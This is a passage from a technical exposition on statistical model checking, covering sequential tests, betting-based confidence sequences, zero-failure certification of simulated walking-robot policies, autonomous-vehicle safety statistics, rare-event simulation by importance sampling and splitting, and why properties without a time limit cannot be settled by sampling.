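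After any fixed number n of runs, the probability that such a test has already answered "above" is a sum of products of p and 1 − p, so it varies continuously with p. It is at most 1% for every p just below 0.95, where "above" would be wrong, so by continuity it is also at most 1% at p = 0.95. By the same argument for p just above 0.95, the probability that the test has already answered "below" is also at most 1% at p = 0.95. The probability that the test has stopped by run n is therefore at most 2% at the threshold. This holds for every n, so the test runs forever there with probability at least 98%.

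When p is close to the threshold but not equal to it, such a test eventually stops, but it may take a very long time. Reijsbergen and colleagues classify tests by what can go wrong when p is this close. Wald's test may give a wrong answer. A confidence interval from a fixed number of runs may contain the threshold and so give no answer. Other tests keep to their stated error probability and always reach an answer if p differs from the threshold, but they need very many runs when the difference is small. In 2014, none of the major model checkers offered a test of this last type.

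In *Statistical Approaches for Probabilistic Model Checking*, Nimal (2010) added Wald's test to the model checker PRISM and tried it on three biological models. The number of runs peaked sharply when the threshold was near the true probability. Budde and colleagues consider Wald's test sound if the indifference region is treated as the error margin, and their tool, modes, includes it.

### What goes wrong when the tester keeps looking

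Zarei and colleagues used a test with no indifference region, which they present as an advantage over Wald's test. They state that whenever p differs from the threshold, their test stops with probability 1 and errs with probability at most α. But the significance level they calculate is valid only for a number of runs chosen in advance, and their test recalculates it after every batch until it is low enough.

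An exact calculation shows how much this raises the error probability. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, α is 0.05 and each batch is a single run. The test returns "below" if there are 2 failures within 3 runs, 3 within 8, 4 within 14, 5 within 20 or 6 within 27. Each of these results has a probability of less than 5% at p = 0.9, so any one of them would be acceptable evidence in a test planned for that number of runs. But here any one of them is enough to end the test, so the chance of error accumulates. If the controller's true p is barely above 0.9, the chance of a wrong "below" is 5.4% by run 8 and 10.5% by run 27, more than twice the stated limit. It continues to rise after that.

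Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this problem affects all the usual intervals, including Hoeffding's and Clopper-Pearson. These intervals narrow in proportion to 1/√n, but by the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed fraction keeps straying from p by more than any fixed multiple of 1/√n as n grows. So if a tester recalculates such an interval after every run at a small enough δ, then for some values of p the interval will, with probability 1, exclude p at some point. A tester who stops when the interval looks good may stop at one of those points.

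The same theorem rules out the guarantee that Zarei and colleagues state. A test with an error probability of at most 5% on each side of the threshold must run forever at least 90% of the time when p is exactly at the threshold. Their test always stops in that case, because the observed fraction eventually strays far enough. Its error probability must therefore exceed α for some values of p near the threshold.

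Their data contain a possible sign of this. In the magnet test with the error limit of 1.10 and a threshold of 0.5, 8 of the 100 repetitions at α = 0.05 disagreed with the majority. This is weak evidence, because an error probability of exactly 5% would produce 8 or more errors about 13% of the time. In most of the other tests, p was well away from the threshold, where the extra looks do little harm.

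A common mistake is to reuse the whole error probability at each new look at the data. Kueffner and colleagues list six published methods for Markov decision processes whose proofs fail for this reason.

One remedy is to divide δ among the looks, just as a team can divide it among several rules. A tester who wants no limit on the number of looks can use 6δ/(π²i²) for look number i, since these amounts add up to δ. This is sound but can take somewhat more runs than necessary, because it treats each look as a new experiment even though the looks share most of their data.

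### Betting against each value of p

A more recent approach is to treat the test as a game. Suppose someone proposes that p = 0.95, and we bet against this, starting with one dollar. Before each run, we choose a probability u that the run will succeed, using only the results so far. A success multiplies our money by u/0.95, and a failure multiplies it by (1 − u)/0.05. If the proposal is right, the average multiplier is

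0.95 · (u/0.95) + 0.05 · ((1 − u)/0.05) = u + (1 − u) = 1.

The game is then fair, and no way of choosing u makes money on average. But if p is 0.99 and we choose u close to 0.99, the money tends to grow exponentially.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, turns this into a test. If the proposal is right, the chance that our money ever reaches 1/δ dollars is at most δ. To see why, suppose we stop betting as soon as we have 1/δ dollars. The game is still fair, so our expected wealth after any number of runs is one dollar. By Markov's inequality, the chance that we have at least 1/δ dollars by then is at most δ. Since this bound holds for every number of runs, it also holds for the chance that we ever reach 1/δ. With δ = 0.01, we can reject the proposal once one dollar has become a hundred, however often we checked along the way.

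Statisticians call the running total in such a game an e-process. To obtain an interval, we play a separate game against every candidate value q between 0 and 1 and keep the values we have not yet rejected. The interval misses the true p only if the total in the game against p reaches 1/δ, and the chance of that ever happening is at most δ. The resulting series of intervals is a confidence sequence. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain that these intervals stay valid whenever the tester stops, so the tester can stop or continue for any reason.

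Kueffner and colleagues describe a way of choosing u that makes the calculation easy. After s successes and f failures in n runs, let u = (s + 1)/(n + 2). The money in the game against q is then

M(q) = s! f! / [(n + 1)! · q^s · (1 − q)^f].

Suppose a controller fails 4 times in 400 runs. In the game against 0.95, one dollar has grown to about 250, so we can reject 0.95 at δ = 0.01. In the game against 0.99, only about one cent is left, so we can't reject 0.99. The values we can't reject, those whose games hold less than 100 dollars, run from 0.953 to 0.9996. A Clopper-Pearson interval with the same δ would run from about 0.969 to 0.998, but it would be valid only if the tester had planned for exactly 400 runs. The confidence sequence gives a wider interval because it lets the tester stop at any time.

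The betting test also needs more runs when none of them fails. It takes 193 successes in a row to reject p = 0.95 and every lower value at δ = 0.01, whereas a one-sided test planned in advance would need 90. It requires no indifference region. If p is exactly 0.95, the game against 0.95 will probably never reach 100 dollars and the tester will go on sampling, as the argument about the threshold implies.

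Bad bets widen the interval but leave it valid, because the game against the true p is fair whatever we bet. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) therefore let simulators guide the bets in tests of real robots. They write the multiplier for a result x as 1 + λ(x − q), where λ is the stake. Setting λ = (u − q)/(q(1 − q)) gives the same game as before. Their version also works for scores between 0 and 1, such as a scaled tracking error, as long as the stake is small enough that the money can't become negative.

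Kueffner and colleagues have built confidence sequences into a tool that finds the highest probability of reaching a goal under any policy in a Markov decision process with unknown probabilities. On standard benchmarks, it needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than an improved version of the only earlier method they know to be sound. Betting accounts for only part of this gain. Averaged over the benchmarks, their new procedure with ordinary Clopper-Pearson intervals needed 1.6 times as many samples as the best method on each benchmark, when δ was divided among looks at the data spaced further and further apart. The Beta version of the betting method, which uses the formula for M(q) above, needed 1.5 times as many.

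## Walking policies that must not fall: what a run of successes proves

A threshold test is very simple if it allows no failures. The tester passes the policy if every run in a long enough series succeeds, and rejects it if any run fails. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) used this kind of check on simulated walking robots in *SMC-ES*, first to examine other people's published policies and then as part of a training method.

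### Twenty-five published policies

The published policies came from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection of trained agents. They control four bodies in the MuJoCo simulator: a humanoid, a four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. The simulator classes some states as unhealthy, for example when the humanoid's torso drops too low. A run satisfies the property, written □≤1000 ¬unhealthy, if the robot stays out of these states for the standard 1,000 steps. Curcio and colleagues set both the tolerated failure rate η and the error probability δ to 1%.

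| Task | Policies checked | Policies that passed | Training algorithms of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 4 | 0 | None |
| Ant | 7 | 1 | ARS |
| Walker2d | 7 | 1 | TD3 |
| Hopper | 7 | 4 | PPO, TD3, ARS, TQC |

Only 6 of the 25 policies passed. The pattern by task is not surprising, because the humanoid is the hardest body to control and the hopper is the simplest. A2C, SAC and TRPO failed all eleven of their checks, but this is weak evidence about the algorithms because there is at most one policy for each combination of task and algorithm.

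All these policies were trained with a bonus for every step in a healthy state. The bonus encourages a robot to stay upright, but training maximizes the average reward, and a policy that walks fast and falls in 3% of runs can still have a high average.

### The zero-failure rule

Let q = 1 − p be the probability that a run fails. If the runs are independent, the chance that N runs all succeed is (1 − q)^N. A certificate that q is at most η is wrong only if q is in fact greater than η, and then the chance of N successes is less than (1 − η)^N. To keep the error probability to at most δ, we therefore need

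(1 − η)^N ≤ δ, or N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − η).

With η = δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 458.2, so the tester needs 459 successes in a row. The programming textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) applies the same reasoning to intermittent bugs but gives 458. That is one too few, because a bug with a 1% failure rate has a 1.002% chance of causing no failures in 458 runs, slightly above the 1% limit.

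For small η, ln(1 − η) is close to −η, so the rule becomes N ≈ (1/η) · ln(1/δ). After N runs without a failure, we can certify a failure rate of at most about 4.6/N at 99% confidence, or 3/N at 95%.

A two-sided estimate takes many more runs. The table compares the zero-failure rule with the Okamoto bound at δ = 0.01, using the same number for the tolerated failure rate and the error margin.

| η or ε | Runs for the zero-failure rule | Runs for a two-sided estimate |
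|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 265 |
| 1% | 459 | 26,492 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 2,649,159 |

Making ε ten times smaller requires about ten times as many runs for the zero-failure check and a hundred times as many for the estimate, because the Okamoto bound grows with 1/ε².

Much of this difference arises because the Okamoto bound has to work even if half the runs fail. *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2017) presents a method that updates an interval for the probability after every run and stops earlier if the interval is close to 0 or 1. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it took 831 runs on average to estimate a probability of 0.005, compared with 18,445 for a probability of one half. The zero-failure rule needs 299 runs at the same settings. So if failures are rare, a good two-sided method needs a few times as many runs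 as the zero-failure rule, not sixty times as many.

### Why no pass-or-fail test needs substantially fewer runs

The zero-failure rule uses the fewest runs possible for any test based only on whether each run passed or failed. If such a test certifies a perfect policy after N successes, it also certifies any other policy that produces N successes. A policy with a failure rate just above η does this with probability almost (1 − η)^N. Keeping the chance of certifying such a policy to at most δ therefore requires (1 − η)^N ≤ δ, which is the condition above.

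A test could use slightly fewer runs if it certified a perfect policy only some of the time. If it did so with probability one half, the condition would become ½(1 − η)^N ≤ δ, and the minimum N for η = δ = 1% would fall from 459 to 390. The number of runs would still be of order (1/η) · ln(1/δ).

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) mentions an engineering study in which 14 runs may be enough to demonstrate 90% reliability with 90% confidence. But a product that fails in 10% of runs has a 23% chance of getting through 14 without a failure, and 90% confidence requires that chance to be at most 10%. A test that records only pass or fail therefore needs at least 22 runs. The figure of 14 must depend on a further assumption, such as one about how failures are distributed over a product's working life.

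Testers can also reduce the number of runs they need by making failures more common. In the textbook's example, a targeted test that raises a bug's failure rate from 1% to 30% reduces the number of runs from 458 to 13. However, testers can use the result to certify the policy under ordinary conditions only if they know how much the targeted test raises the failure rate. Such methods matter most for rates far below 1%, as in driving, where even 1/η runs may be too many.

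### What a rejection means

The zero-failure rule needs few runs, but it rejects many policies that meet the requirement. With 459 runs, a policy that falls in 0.5% of runs, half the limit, has only a 10% chance of passing. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 63%. To pass with 95% probability, a policy can fall only about once in 9,000 runs.

We can therefore conclude that each of the 19 rejected policies reached an unhealthy state at least once, but not that its failure rate is above 1%. A table of estimated failure rates would have been more informative. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) later estimated these rates for policies trained with standard reinforcement learning to balance a pole and fly a quadrotor. On the smaller of two sets of starting states, the rates ranged from 2.55% to 47.62%, all above the 1% limit.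 The walking policies may or may not have similar failure rates.

A tester who wants to reject fewer good policies can do more runs and allow some failures. Allowing one failure raises the minimum number of runs from 459 to 662, and a policy with a failure rate of 0.1% then passes 86% of the time instead of 63%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends choosing the number of tests based on both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one, and considers a system whose true failure rate is about half the limit. Suppose the limit is 1%, the true rate is 0.5%, and we accept a 1% risk of certifying a bad policy and a 10% risk of rejecting a good one. The usual normal-approximation formula then gives about 4,100 runs, about nine times as many as the zero-failure rule requires.

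### Training until a candidate passes

Curcio and colleagues use the check in a training method called SMC-ES to produce policies that pass it. The method works with situations, each consisting of a starting state and all the random disturbances that will follow. A situation determines everything that happens in a run, so the training program can repeat a failed run exactly.

1. The program draws a batch of situations and keeps a small, representative set for training.
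2. It trains a neural network on this set with an evolution strategy. This means trying random changes to the network's parameters in pairs, each change together with its opposite, and moving the parameters toward the changes that do better. The program concentrates on the situations that the present policy handles worst, and penalizes unhealthy states. It keeps the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those that are safe in the whole set.
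3. It sets a reward target slightly below the lowest reward that this candidate earned in training, and tests the candidate in fresh situations. A run fails if the robot enters an unhealthy state or earns less than the target.
4. If no run fails, the program returns the policy with a certificate. Otherwise it adds failed situations to the training set, trains the policy further until it handles the larger set, and returns to step 3.

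The program gives up without a certificate if it uses all its computing time first.

Step 3 needs fresh situations because training selects each candidate for its success on the training set. Guarantees based on the training samples themselves need different mathematics. The program also fixes the reward target before it draws the fresh situations, so a single zero-failure check can cover both safety and reward.

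### Does δ still hold after many candidates?

SMC-ES uses the same δ in every round. In their proof of correctness, Curcio and colleagues use the guarantee for a single check to conclude that the returned policy meets the requirement with confidence 1 − δ. But the program returns the first candidate that passes, and each earlier candidate also had a chance to pass by luck.

Suppose training keeps producing candidates that fall in slightly more than 1% of runs, and each check uses 459 runs. The chance of a wrong certificate is then about 1% in each round. The chance that the program has returned a bad policy is about 9.5% after ten rounds and about 50% after 70. With no limit on the number of rounds, the program would eventually certify a bad policy with probability 1. Drawing fresh situations each time keeps each check valid, but the risk of a wrong certificate still accumulates over the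 rounds.

The remedy is to divide δ among the rounds, just as a tester can divide it among repeated looks at the same data. If there are at most ten rounds, the program can use δ/10 in each, which raises the number of runs per round from 459 to 688. If there is no maximum, it can use the same series as before, 6δ/(π²i²) in round i, which requires 508 runs in the first round, 966 in the tenth and 1,425 in the hundredth. The correction adds relatively few runs because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

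Curcio, Cao and Caccamo's later method needs the correction even more. Once a policy passes, their program enlarges the set of starting states and trains again, and every enlargement can bring several more checks. They restart each check from scratch and correctly point out that the guarantee applies only to the final policy, but that policy was still selected through many checks.

### How many runs the published checks used

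Curcio and colleagues write that a successful check involved "well over 1000" situations in a row, more than twice the minimum. They take the check from Esposito, Leva and colleagues' *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems with Formal Quality Guarantees* (2025), which similarly combined simulation, optimization and statistical model checking to design controllers for a system with 1,276 equations. The theorem behind the check, as restated in *SMC-ES*, guarantees that the check ends and that a result without counterexamples supports the certificate, but it does not specify the number of runs.

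The later paper by Curcio, Cao and Caccamo cites the sequential method of Jegourel and colleagues for this step. According to its main theorem, that method stops after about 1,100 runs at 1% and 1% if no run fails. The published pseudocode has an extra factor of two and would stop after about 1,700. Both figures fit "well over 1000", and a two-sided method would explain why the check takes longer than necessary. The match isn't conclusive, because the same university group also works with other stopping rules, including the two that Picchiami compares in *On Optimizing Simulation-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems via Statistical Model Checking*.

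The extra runs largely make up for the gap in the proof. A policy with a failure rate of 1% completes 1,000 runs without a failure only 0.0043% of the time. If every successful check used at least 1,000 runs, the total chance of a wrong certificate would stay below 1% for up to 231 rounds. The published certificates may therefore be sound at the stated δ, even though the general argument for the method is not.

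### The humanoid that "never falls"

For the humanoid, SMC-ES produced a policy with a certified minimum reward of 12,240 in at least 99% of runs. DACER, the best of the ordinary reinforcement learning methods in the comparison, averaged 11,888. This is a strong result for SMC-ES, since such a minimum is harder to achieve than an average. SMC-ES came third on the walker and the hopper and fifth on the ant, again with its minimum compared to the other methods' averages.

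The drawback was computing time. Training the humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or about 10,900 hours on a single processor. The ordinary methods took 5 to 20 hours with one graphics card.

Curcio and colleagues also trained policies under a speed limit and reported no violations for any of the six bodies they tried. CPPO-PID, one of the ordinary methods, also averaged zero violations for the humanoid, but this is weaker evidence because the averages for ordinary methods come from ten assessment rounds. If each round were one run, ten successes would show only that the failure rate is below 37%, at 99% confidence.

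In further experiments, Curcio and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1% to the robot's sensor readings and motor commands. They trained new policies with this noise instead of testing the old ones under it, and all the new policies passed.

| Task | Certified minimum reward without noise | With noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 10,978 | −10% |
| Ant | 6,505 | 5,766 | −11% |
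| Walker2d | 6,482 | 4,722 | −27% |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 3,272 | −13% |

Training with noise took more steps but fewer checks, probably because the noise had already exposed the policies to a wider range of situations. The certificates cover only noise of this kind and size, not a sensor that fails completely or always reads 5% too high.

Curcio and colleagues write that their policy guarantees that the humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state", but their definition requires only that, with confidence of at least 99%, the probability that the robot falls or misses its reward target is at most 1%. A robot that fell in 1% of runs would meet this definition, and it would have a 63% chance of falling at least once in 100 runs. If the final check used 1,000 runs, the zero-failure rule lowers the limit to 0.46% for that check taken alone, which still allows about one fall in 220 runs.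 No finite number of successes could justify the word "never". For example, a humanoid that falls once in 100,000 runs would pass a check of 1,000 runs 99% of the time.

The phrase "regardless of its initial state" is also stronger than the definition, which averages over starting states and so allows a policy that always falls from a few rare ones. Curcio and colleagues used the simulator's default starting states, in which the humanoid stands almost upright with small random changes to its joints and velocities. The certificate doesn't cover starts from a crouch or falls after step 1,000.

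## Driving: failures too rare to meet by chance

Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. If we count each mile as a run, this failure rate is almost a million times lower than the 1% limit in the checks of walking robots. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, calculated how far an automated fleet would have to drive to show that it is no worse than people. With no deaths at all, the zero-failure rule gives

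ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

The fleet would probably need to drive much further, because even a good automated driver will sometimes be in a fatal crash. If its true fatality rate is 20% below the human rate, the fleet must drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement at 95% confidence. That would take the same hundred cars 518 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety by test driving alone before they release a car.

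This calculation uses only a car's miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher objects that developers already have reasons for confidence before a car goes on the road, and that we should ask how much the driving adds to them. The researcher accepts that strong claims are still hard to prove, because the answer depends heavily on how confident one was beforehand.

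### What 271 million driverless miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
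| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The figures for serious injury or death imply about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. An exact 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is at least 85% if the human benchmark is right. The benchmark for all injuries includes a correction for crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million driverless miles.

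Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has so far driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the 2013 national rate, we would expect three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, we would fall just short of 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than the national rate, and a single death would raise the distance needed to 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, since it includes motorways and country roads.

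The figure of 11 billion miles is for an improvement of only 20%, and a larger improvement would take fewer miles to demonstrate. If an automated driver reduced deaths by 80%, a test of about 580 million miles that allowed up to two deaths would have an 87% chance of showing that it is safer than people.

The Waymo figures combine many versions of the software, so they are not a certificate for the version now in use. They cover surface streets in cities without much snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have noted the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads. A new version has no road miles, so its developer has to rely largely on simulation.

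### Relative error

Ordinary sampling needs as many runs in a simulator as on the road. For a failure probability of one in a hundred million, an error margin of 0.01 is useless, because an estimate of zero would fall within it. The margin has to be a fraction of the probability. From here on, p is the probability of failure in one run.

After k runs, the observed fraction of failures has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/k). Dividing by p gives the relative standard deviation, √((1 − p)/(pk)). For an estimate within 10% of p at 95% confidence, 1.96 of these standard deviations must equal 0.1, so

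k = (1.96/0.1)² · (1 − p)/p ≈ 384/p.

The tester has to see about 384 failures, however small p is. If p is 10⁻⁸, that takes 38.4 billion runs, or about 1,200 years on a single processor at one second per run. Kalra and Paddock use the same formula with a margin of 20%, which requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human fatality rate.

### Importance sampling

One way to reduce this number is importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Suppose a car crashes if and only if the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the car's camera drops out at the same moment. Each event has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per run, and they are independent, so p = 10⁻⁸.

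1. Change the simulator so that each event happens in half of all runs. A quarter of the runs now end in a crash.
2. Give each crash a weight equal to its probability in the original simulator divided by its probability in the changed one. Here the weight is (0.0001/0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁸.
3. Add up the weights of all the crashes and divide by the total number of runs, including those without a crash.

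On average, the result is 0.25 × 4 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁸, which is correct. The method works for any change that leaves every kind of failure possible, because multiplying by the weight exactly cancels the change in probability. Here, 1,152 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%.

The example is easy because we know what causes the crash. When the car uses a neural network, the tester usually has to find out from the simulations which combinations of events are dangerous.

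### Importance splitting

Importance splitting concentrates computing time on runs that have already come close to failure, without changing the probabilities. The tester needs a score for how close a state is to failure, such as the time until the car would hit the vehicle ahead if both kept their current speeds. Thresholds on this score divide the path to a crash into levels.

1. Start N runs from ordinary conditions. Stop each one when it reaches the first level or ends safely, and save the state of every run that reaches the level.
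2. Start N new runs from the saved states, with fresh random events, and record the fraction that reach the next level.
3. Repeat this until the last level, which is failure itself.
4. Multiply the fractions from all the levels to estimate the failure probability.

This version, called Fixed Effort, uses a fixed number of runs at each level. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) also describes RESTART, which splits a run into several copies when it reaches a higher level and merges them if they fall back.

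Suppose there are eight levels, and a run at any level reaches the next with probability 0.1. The failure probability is then 0.1⁸ = 10⁻⁸. With N runs per level, the square of each fraction's relative standard deviation is 0.9/(0.1 × N) = 9/N. For a product of independent estimates, these squares approximately add up, which gives 72/N for all eight levels. A relative error of 10% at 95% confidence therefore requires

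N = 384 × 72 ≈ 27,660 runs per level,

or about 221,000 partial runs in total, instead of 38.4 billion full ones. The table shows how the total depends on the number of levels.

| Levels | Chance of reaching the next level | Total number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000001 | 38.4 billion |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 15.4 million |
| 4 | 0.01 | 609,000 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 221,000 |
| 16 | 0.32 | 213,000 |

The calculation assumes that every saved state at a level has the same chance of reaching the next level. In practice, some states are much more dangerous than others, so the result depends on which ones the early runs happened to find.

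This form of splitting requires a simulator that can save its state in the middle of a run and restart from that point. The saved state must include the policy's memory as well as the positions of the cars.

A good score is harder to obtain. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) explains that constructing one isn't easy to automate, so the user has to do it by hand. Some later methods derive a score from a formal model by counting the transitions that remain before failure. But *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) points out that earlier automatic methods are ineffective when a failure is rare because it depends on unlikely timing. For example, a car may be one step from a crash that happens only if a sensor fails during a particular tenth of a second. Counting steps would rate that state as very dangerous, even though a crash is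 still very unlikely.

### How a bad choice gives a confident underestimate

Suppose the car in the importance sampling example can also crash when a pedestrian steps out onto an icy road. The ice and the pedestrian each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, so this type of crash has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the total crash probability is 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. If the tester doesn't know about this type and leaves the probabilities of ice and pedestrians unchanged, the 1,152 runs will include such a crash only about 0.1% of the time. In nearly every experiment, the estimate will be close to 10⁻⁸ with an apparent error of about 10%, although the true probability is about a hundred times higher.

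The method is still correct on average. If a crash of the second type did appear, its weight could be a hundred million times that of the others, and the estimate would be far too high. But a tester who runs the experiment once will almost certainly get the low estimate. The interval is narrow because the method calculates it from the variation among the crashes it found, which are all of the same type.

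In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), Arief, Huang and colleagues prove that this can happen even with very large samples, and show it in a two-dimensional example with two separate failure regions. They knew both regions, so they could calculate the true failure probability accurately. A simple version of the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the sampling distribution automatically, found only one region. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although their apparent relative error was below 5% in most settings. Estimates from adaptive splitting, which chooses the levels during the experiment, were 30% to 40% too low.

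Splitting can go wrong in a similar way if the score is badly chosen. If the score measures only the distance to the vehicle ahead, a car about to hit a cyclist from the side may have a low score until the crash, and almost all the runs then go to rear-end collisions. Repeating the experiment may not expose the problem, because every repetition uses the same score.

Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of an estimate. They train a neural network to mark out a region that contains every possible failure, and use importance sampling to find the probability of that region. In a simulated test of a car following a human driver, they report that 1,000 runs would be enough to check for a crash rate below 10⁻⁸. This would take about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for ordinary sampling.

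Their guarantee requires that any situation more extreme than a failure is also a failure. That is plausible for a car that follows a simple rule when the vehicle ahead brakes increasingly hard, but much less so for a neural network, which may handle heavy rain and darkness correctly and fail in light rain at dusk.

### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

Many testing tools use falsification, which searches for a single failing scenario without estimating how often failures occur. Adaptive stress testing is a variant that searches for the most probable failure, using reinforcement learning to control the other cars and the sensor noise. Both help with debugging because an engineer can replay the failure and fix its cause.

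A failure found this way proves that p is above zero but gives little information about its size. Even the probability of the most likely failure may be far below p, because there may be millions of slightly different ways to crash. A search that finds no failures doesn't provide a certificate, because it may have missed the scenarios where they occur. The zero-failure rule doesn't apply to it, since that rule requires runs drawn at random from the conditions of use.

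In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) estimated the probability of failure for OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. OpenPilot uses neural networks to interpret camera images and a conventional planner to control the car. Each run simulated up to ten seconds of driving on a stretch of highway with five other vehicles. The starting positions, speeds, weather and other drivers' behaviour varied at random. A run counted as a failure if the car crashed or came within 0.1 seconds of a collision.

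Norden and colleagues used adaptive splitting on whole scenarios, which doesn't require saved states. They began with 450 random scenarios, then repeatedly discarded the safest ones and replaced them with copies of the more dangerous ones. They made small random changes to the copies, consistent with the original distribution of traffic and weather. To do this, they had to modify OpenPilot so that the same scenario always gave the same result.

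The failure rate was about 1 in 10,000 simulations, or one failure per 1,250 miles. The reference value came from 160,000 ordinary simulations, which would contain only about 16 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 50%. Estimating it to within 10% would take 3.8 million simulations.

For the rarest events, splitting reduced the variance up to tenfold compared with the same number of ordinary simulations. In the idealised calculation, four levels with a probability of 0.1 each would reduce it about 70-fold. Ordinary sampling was more efficient for events with a probability above 1 in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then trained a generative model on the failures and used it for importance sampling, which reduced the variance about a hundredfold.

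The failures fell into four groups, split by rain or direct sunlight and by a low or high difference in speed between the vehicles. In one crash, sunlight blinded the camera, and the vision system correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead. The planner did not account for this uncertainty and accelerated into the other car. Falsification could have found the same crash, but would not have shown the relative frequency of such crashes. Under the generative model, the typical failure in rain was twice as likely as the typical failure in sunlight.

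The rate of 1 in 1,250 miles applies to OpenPilot without a radar or an attentive human driver, in the traffic that Norden and colleagues modelled. Splitting and importance sampling reduce the number of simulations needed to estimate that rate, but they can't correct for differences between the simulator and real driving.

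## A hidden exit: why no number of runs settles a property without a time limit

Each driving simulation ended after a few seconds. A warehouse robot's patrol has no natural end, and its most important rule, never to drive off the edge of the loading dock, may have no time limit either. For such a rule, a failure too rare to appear in the sample can change the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.

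### Two warehouses with the same data

Suppose the policy keeps the robot circling safely forever in a sealed warehouse. A leaky warehouse is identical, except that at each step the robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of going over the edge.

The rule is □¬edge. In the sealed warehouse, p = 1. In the leaky warehouse, the chance of n safe steps in a row is (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the robot is certain to fall eventually and p = 0. At ten steps per second, it falls after a little over three years on average.

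A tester records 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps, or ten million steps in total. The chance that the leaky warehouse produces no fall in that time is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.990.

If there is no fall, recordings from the leaky warehouse have exactly the same distribution as recordings from the sealed one, so no analysis can tell them apart. A fall occurs in only 1% of cases. With δ = 0.05, a sound test must pass the sealed warehouse at least 95% of the time and the leaky one at most 5% of the time. But any test that passes the sealed warehouse at least 95% of the time also passes the leaky one at least 0.990 × 0.95 = 94% of the time.

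A larger budget doesn't solve the problem, because the leak could be smaller. Let N be the total number of steps and q the probability of a fall at each step. Then for every test,

Pr(pass in leaky) ≥ (1 − q)ᴺ · Pr(pass in sealed) ≥ (1 − qN) · Pr(pass in sealed).

If the test has an error probability of at most δ in both warehouses, this gives δ ≥ (1 − qN)(1 − δ). The tester must choose N without knowing q, so the inequality must hold for arbitrarily small q. Therefore δ ≥ 1/2, which the tester could achieve by ignoring the runs and tossing a coin. Three billion steps would reveal a leak of one in a billion about 95% of the time, but the tester can't know that the leak is that large.

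Tests whose stopping point depends on the data, such as the betting tests, have the same limitation. If such a test always stops eventually in the sealed warehouse, there is some N such that it stops within N steps 99.9% of the time. It will then almost always miss a leak much smaller than 1/N.

An indifference region doesn't help here, because the two values of p are 0 and 1, as far apart as they can be. It solved the earlier problem, where a test could fail to reach a decision if p was exactly at the threshold. The system's size doesn't cause the difficulty either, since two states are enough to describe the leaky warehouse.

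A hidden exit can also lead to success. Daca and colleagues describe a chain in which half the runs reach a goal and the others end up alternating between two states. A transition from one of those states to the goal, however improbable, would raise the probability of success from 0.5 to 1.

### What ten million safe steps prove

By the zero-failure rule, 10,000 safe runs limit the probability of a fall within 1,000 steps to

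1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.03%

at 95% confidence. This certificate is correct for both warehouses, since the true probability is 0 in the sealed one and 0.0001% in the leaky one.

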